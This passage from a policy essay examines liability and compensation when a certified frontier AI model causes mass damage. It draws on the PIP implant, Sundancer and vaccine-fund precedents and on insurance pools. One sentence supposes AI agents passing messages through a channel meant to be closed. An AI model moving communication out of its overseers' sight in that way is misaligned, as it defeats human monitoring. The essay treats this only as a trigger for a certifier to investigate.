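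PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit by TÜV. But it overturned part of the 2021 judgment because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004.

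TÜV's defence deserves some weight. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, switched production to the approved gel before they arrived and hid the evidence. TÜV told the court that the implants' rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was in line with other manufacturers', and that matching gel orders to implants would have been complicated. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not test finished implants, and that criminal courts found it to be a victim of the fraud. But a certifier that checks purchasing records should notice when a manufacturer stops buying its main ingredient.

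French courts have continued to side with patients. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) lists two more Cour de cassation rulings, from 2024, that the certifier could be liable. In January 2026, a court in Toulon awarded 371 women final damages of €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The awards came almost sixteen years after the fraud was discovered, and the women's lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years.

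An AI certifier could face a similar rule. It would have to investigate if it saw records of agents passing messages through a channel that was supposed to be closed, but it would not have to suspect every developer of fraud. The German contract ruling also matters, because the owners of equipment wrecked in a cyberattack would probably never have heard of the model's certificate. A certification law should therefore state that it exists to protect third parties, so that a court doesn't have to infer this years later.

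Even if a claim succeeds, the certifier may not have enough money to pay it. In 2014, Mediapart reported that lawyers were seeking €16,000 per victim and that as many as 400,000 women could join the case, which could cost TÜV about €6 billion. A certifier with $50 million would go bankrupt after paying only a small fraction of such a claim.

### A small fee and a sunken cruise ship

Courts have been less sympathetic to companies that sue the certifier they hired. In June 1984, the cruise ship Sundancer hit an underwater rock off British Columbia. It was designed to survive with any two of its thirteen watertight compartments flooded, but water spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste pipes that had no valves. The ship sank at a nearby pier. Less than two weeks earlier, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a private body that inspects ships, had certified that the ship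 met international safety standards and ABS's own rules.

The owners had paid ABS $85,000 and sued it for $264 million. The Second Circuit dismissed their claims in *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). The judges thought such a small fee could not have been intended to cover such a large risk, and that the industry could not survive if it did. (The judges put the claim at seven hundred times the fee, but these figures make it about 3,100 times.) The owners also controlled the ship and had a duty to make it seaworthy. The judges compared them to a truck owner who neglects the brakes and then sues the inspection service that passed the truck.

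By this reasoning, a developer that left out a safeguard could not pass its losses on to the certifier that missed the omission. That seems right, because otherwise careless developers could use a certificate as very cheap insurance.

The Second Circuit distinguished the owners from injured third parties who had relied on a certificate. It cited a New York case in which a buyer of beans won a suit against the weigher the seller had hired. The victims of the $20 billion attack are also third parties, but unlike the bean buyer, they did not rely on a certificate. They would have to persuade a court that the certifier owed a duty of care to people who never saw its work.

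An English case, *The Nicholas H*, shows how a liability cap can make this harder. A surveyor for a ship certifier approved temporary repairs to a cracked hull, and the ship sank with $6 million of cargo. International rules limited the shipowner's liability to about $500,000, so the cargo's owner sued the certifier for the rest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim in 1995, even assuming the surveyor had been careless. One reason was that the claim would upset how the international rules divided losses between shipowners and cargo owners. One judge dissented, and a critic on Mondaq calls the decision disappointing and anachronistic.

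People harmed by an AI developer whose liability is capped would be in much the same position as the cargo owner. A court might conclude that the legislature had already decided how to divide the loss and that allowing a claim against the certifier would undo that decision. A legislature that wants certifiers to remain liable for losses above the developer's cap should write that into the law.

### Why governments rarely pay for bad certificates

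Victims might prefer that a government issue the certificates, since it has far more than $50 million, but governments usually cannot be sued over certification decisions. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), a Supreme Court case, arose from a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris in 1973 that killed most of the people on board. The airline and victims' families argued that federal aviation officials had negligently certified the aircraft, because a waste bin in the lavatory did not meet the fire safety rules.

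US law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, except over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement about policy. Aviation officials could not inspect every part of every aircraft, so they checked a sample and relied on manufacturers for the rest. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that choosing how to divide limited inspectors was such a policy decision. Otherwise, a jury could second-guess the whole inspection programme because of a single crash.

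The exception does not apply when officials skip a mandatory step, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. If an AI law required a specified test before certification and the agency issued the certificate without it, victims might have a case. They probably would not have one if the agency ran the test and misjudged the result.

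Private certifiers can sometimes share the state's protection from liability. ABS had issued the Sundancer's international safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, and Bahamian law gave immunity to anyone doing such work in good faith. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would also give licensed IVOs some immunity. Under the final text of SB 813, California must distance itself by announcing that publishing its criteria for IVOs does not amount to endorsing any AI model.

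It makes sense to protect public officials from liability, because they might otherwise refuse to certify anything. But if the same law also limits what the developer owes, the state takes away a claim that victims would have had and gives them nothing in return. That is a strong argument for making the state help pay for the harm the developer doesn't cover.

### Paying certifiers to be accurate

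A certifier with little to lose, like a developer with few assets, has only a weak reason to fear lawsuits. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $2 million and reduces the chance of the $20 billion attack by half a percentage point, preventing $100 million of expected harm. A certifier that can lose only $50 million would save at most $250,000 in expected liability, so it has no financial reason to run the extra tests. Its income matters more than its liability, since that income may come from developers who prefer an easy audit.

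A randomised trial in India measured how much this matters. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of them, they made four changes:

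- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent teams repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. They typically recorded readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on plants in the new one, so their false reports under the old system were not due to a lack of skill.

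This is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects how they audit. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of a frontier model, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney. The closest equivalent for AI certifiers would be to test them secretly on models with planted flaws.

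SB 813 addresses only part of the problem. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must also be free of the company's control, and the state must consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but auditors in Gujarat knew what their customers wanted without one. A developer can still choose the IVO with a reputation for being the most lenient, or hire a different one the year after a harsh report.

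Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter safeguards. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, they want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

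An AI scheme could copy Gujarat more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose each model's certifier and pay it from the fund. Random assignment would be less useful with only three competent certifiers, each of which might specialise in a different danger. But even then, a developer could not fire a certifier for failing its model. That safeguard seems a minimum condition if the certificate removes victims' rights.

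### Who could cover the other $18.95 billion?

Better certificates would make disasters rarer, but someone would still have to pay for those that happened. One approach is to require developers to carry liability insurance, much as the SAFETY Act does for makers of anti-terrorism technology. This guarantees that even a small developer can pay the $1 billion it owes, but it doesn't cover the remaining $18.95 billion, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Requiring the certifier to carry $500 million of cover would reduce the remainder to $18.5 billion.

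Insurers have also been wary of AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. That month, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard liability policies that Verisk, a data company, drafts for American insurers. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London do sell cover for mistakes by companies' AI tools. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 1.5% of the loss in the example.

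Insurers are understandably cautious. They can insure millions of cars because most drivers do not crash on the same day, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, and a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have no record of past AI disasters on which to base prices. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit AI cover, which would at least create demand for it.

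#### An industry pool

The nuclear industry shares the cost of large accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys private insurance for its reactors, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion.

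If five AI developers each promised to pay $2 billion after a disaster, the pool would provide $10 billion and leave $8.95 billion uncovered. Members would have a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But the United States has more than 90 nuclear reactors to share the bill for an accident, while there are only a few frontier AI developers, some of which might not have $2 billion to spare. A pool would also have to be compulsory, or the riskiest developer could stay out.

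Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification by a federal body. They acknowledge that the damage from a disaster could exceed the compensation available. They also point out that nuclear operators remain responsible for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' own security was inadequate. Ball's plan, by contrast, would protect certified developers from most claims over misuse. Anyone who cites nuclear power as a precedent for a cap should also accept its rule on harm caused by outsiders.

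#### A state backstop

A government can also promise to pay once losses pass a certain level. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After a certified terrorist attack, the government now reimburses insurers for 80% of their losses above a deductible, up to a programme-wide limit of $100 billion a year. In exchange, insurers must offer terrorism cover.

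If the state paid 80% of the $18.95 billion, it would owe $15.16 billion, leaving $3.79 billion unpaid. A government can borrow such a sum overnight, but no private pool can. It is also fair for the state to pay, since it approved the certifier and limited the victims' claims. But free protection from taxpayers subsidises the riskiest companies most. A state could reduce the subsidy by charging developers an annual fee that rose with the danger their models posed, though, like insurers, it would have difficulty setting the price.

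#### A no-fault fund

The US vaccine injury programme comes closest to giving people fair compensation in exchange for limits on their right to sue. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the vaccine business, and Congress feared shortages. Under a 1986 law, an injured person must first apply to a federal programme, which pays without proof that anybody was careless. The programme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in its table and appears within a set time. A tax on vaccines funds the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot claim the vaccine's design was defective.

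A programme like this for AI would spare the owners of the wrecked equipment a long dispute over whether the developer was careless. They would only have to prove that a certified model materially helped the attacker. That could still be difficult, because damage from an AI-assisted attack may look like damage from any other attack. Developers would have to keep logs and give the fund access to them.

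The size of the payments is a bigger problem. Vaccine injuries occur in small numbers every year, and the programme pays at most $250,000 for a death, so a steady tax can cover the cost. An AI fund might pay nothing for decades and then owe $18.95 billion in a week. If the chance of the attack were 1% a year, a levy of $189.5 million a year would match the expected cost, but the fund would need a century to save the full amount. If the attack came sooner, the fund would have to borrow from the state and repay the loan through later levies.

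A no-fault fund also does nothing to make developers more careful unless it can recover money from those that were careless. In the example, the fund could pay victims immediately and then sue the developer, using lawyers and technical experts that few victims could afford. A $1 billion cap would limit how much the fund could recover, just as it would for victims. Of the four options, a fund financed by developers, backed by a state loan and entitled to sue careless developers, would do the most for victims without reducing the financial incentive to make models safe. But the more the fund can recover from a developer, the less protection the certificate gives that developer.

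### When the victims live in another country

The PIP case involved French breast implants, a German certifier and patients around the world. European approval opened markets in more than 60 countries to the implants, and 341 of the 371 women who won damages in Toulon in 2026 were British. But PIP's insurance policy with Allianz covered only harm in France and its overseas territories, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice found that this restriction did not unlawfully discriminate by nationality. DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that a patient in Germany had no claim on the insurance, even though she had the same kind of implant as a French patient.

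A national AI fund could create the same gap. Suppose an American certificate caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, and the model causes $20 billion of damage, half of it in France. If all victims share the $1 billion in proportion to their losses, the French victims receive $500 million for $10 billion of damage. If an American fund then compensates only American victims, the French bear the other $9.5 billion, although they had no vote on the cap.

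A French court might refuse to apply the American cap. The victims would then have to collect the money, which could be hard if the developer had few assets in Europe. Alternatively, a court might apply the law of the country that issued the certificate. In the Sundancer case, the ship was converted in Sweden and sank off Canada, and its owner was a Panamanian company with Swedish, Finnish and American backers. The Second Circuit applied the law of the Bahamas, largely because the owners had chosen to register the ship there. That reasoning is fair to a company that picks a country for its own convenience, but it would be unfair to a French factory owner who had no part in the choice.

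The state that issued the certificate should normally pay first. It chose the standards, approved the certifier and limited the developer's liability, and it is the only state that can correct all three decisions. If foreign victims bore the cost, a state could attract developers with lenient certificates while people abroad carried the risk. Space law follows a similar principle. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must compensate other states for damage the satellite does on the ground, whether or not anyone proves fault. This applies even if a private company owns the satellite.

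Few governments would agree to pay unlimited claims from victims abroad, and the victims' own government may be able to pay them much sooner. It could compensate its residents and then claim the money back from the state that issued the certificate. Countries could agree to this when they decide whether to recognise one another's certificates. France, for example, might accept an American certificate as evidence in its courts only if the American fund covered French victims on the same terms as Americans.
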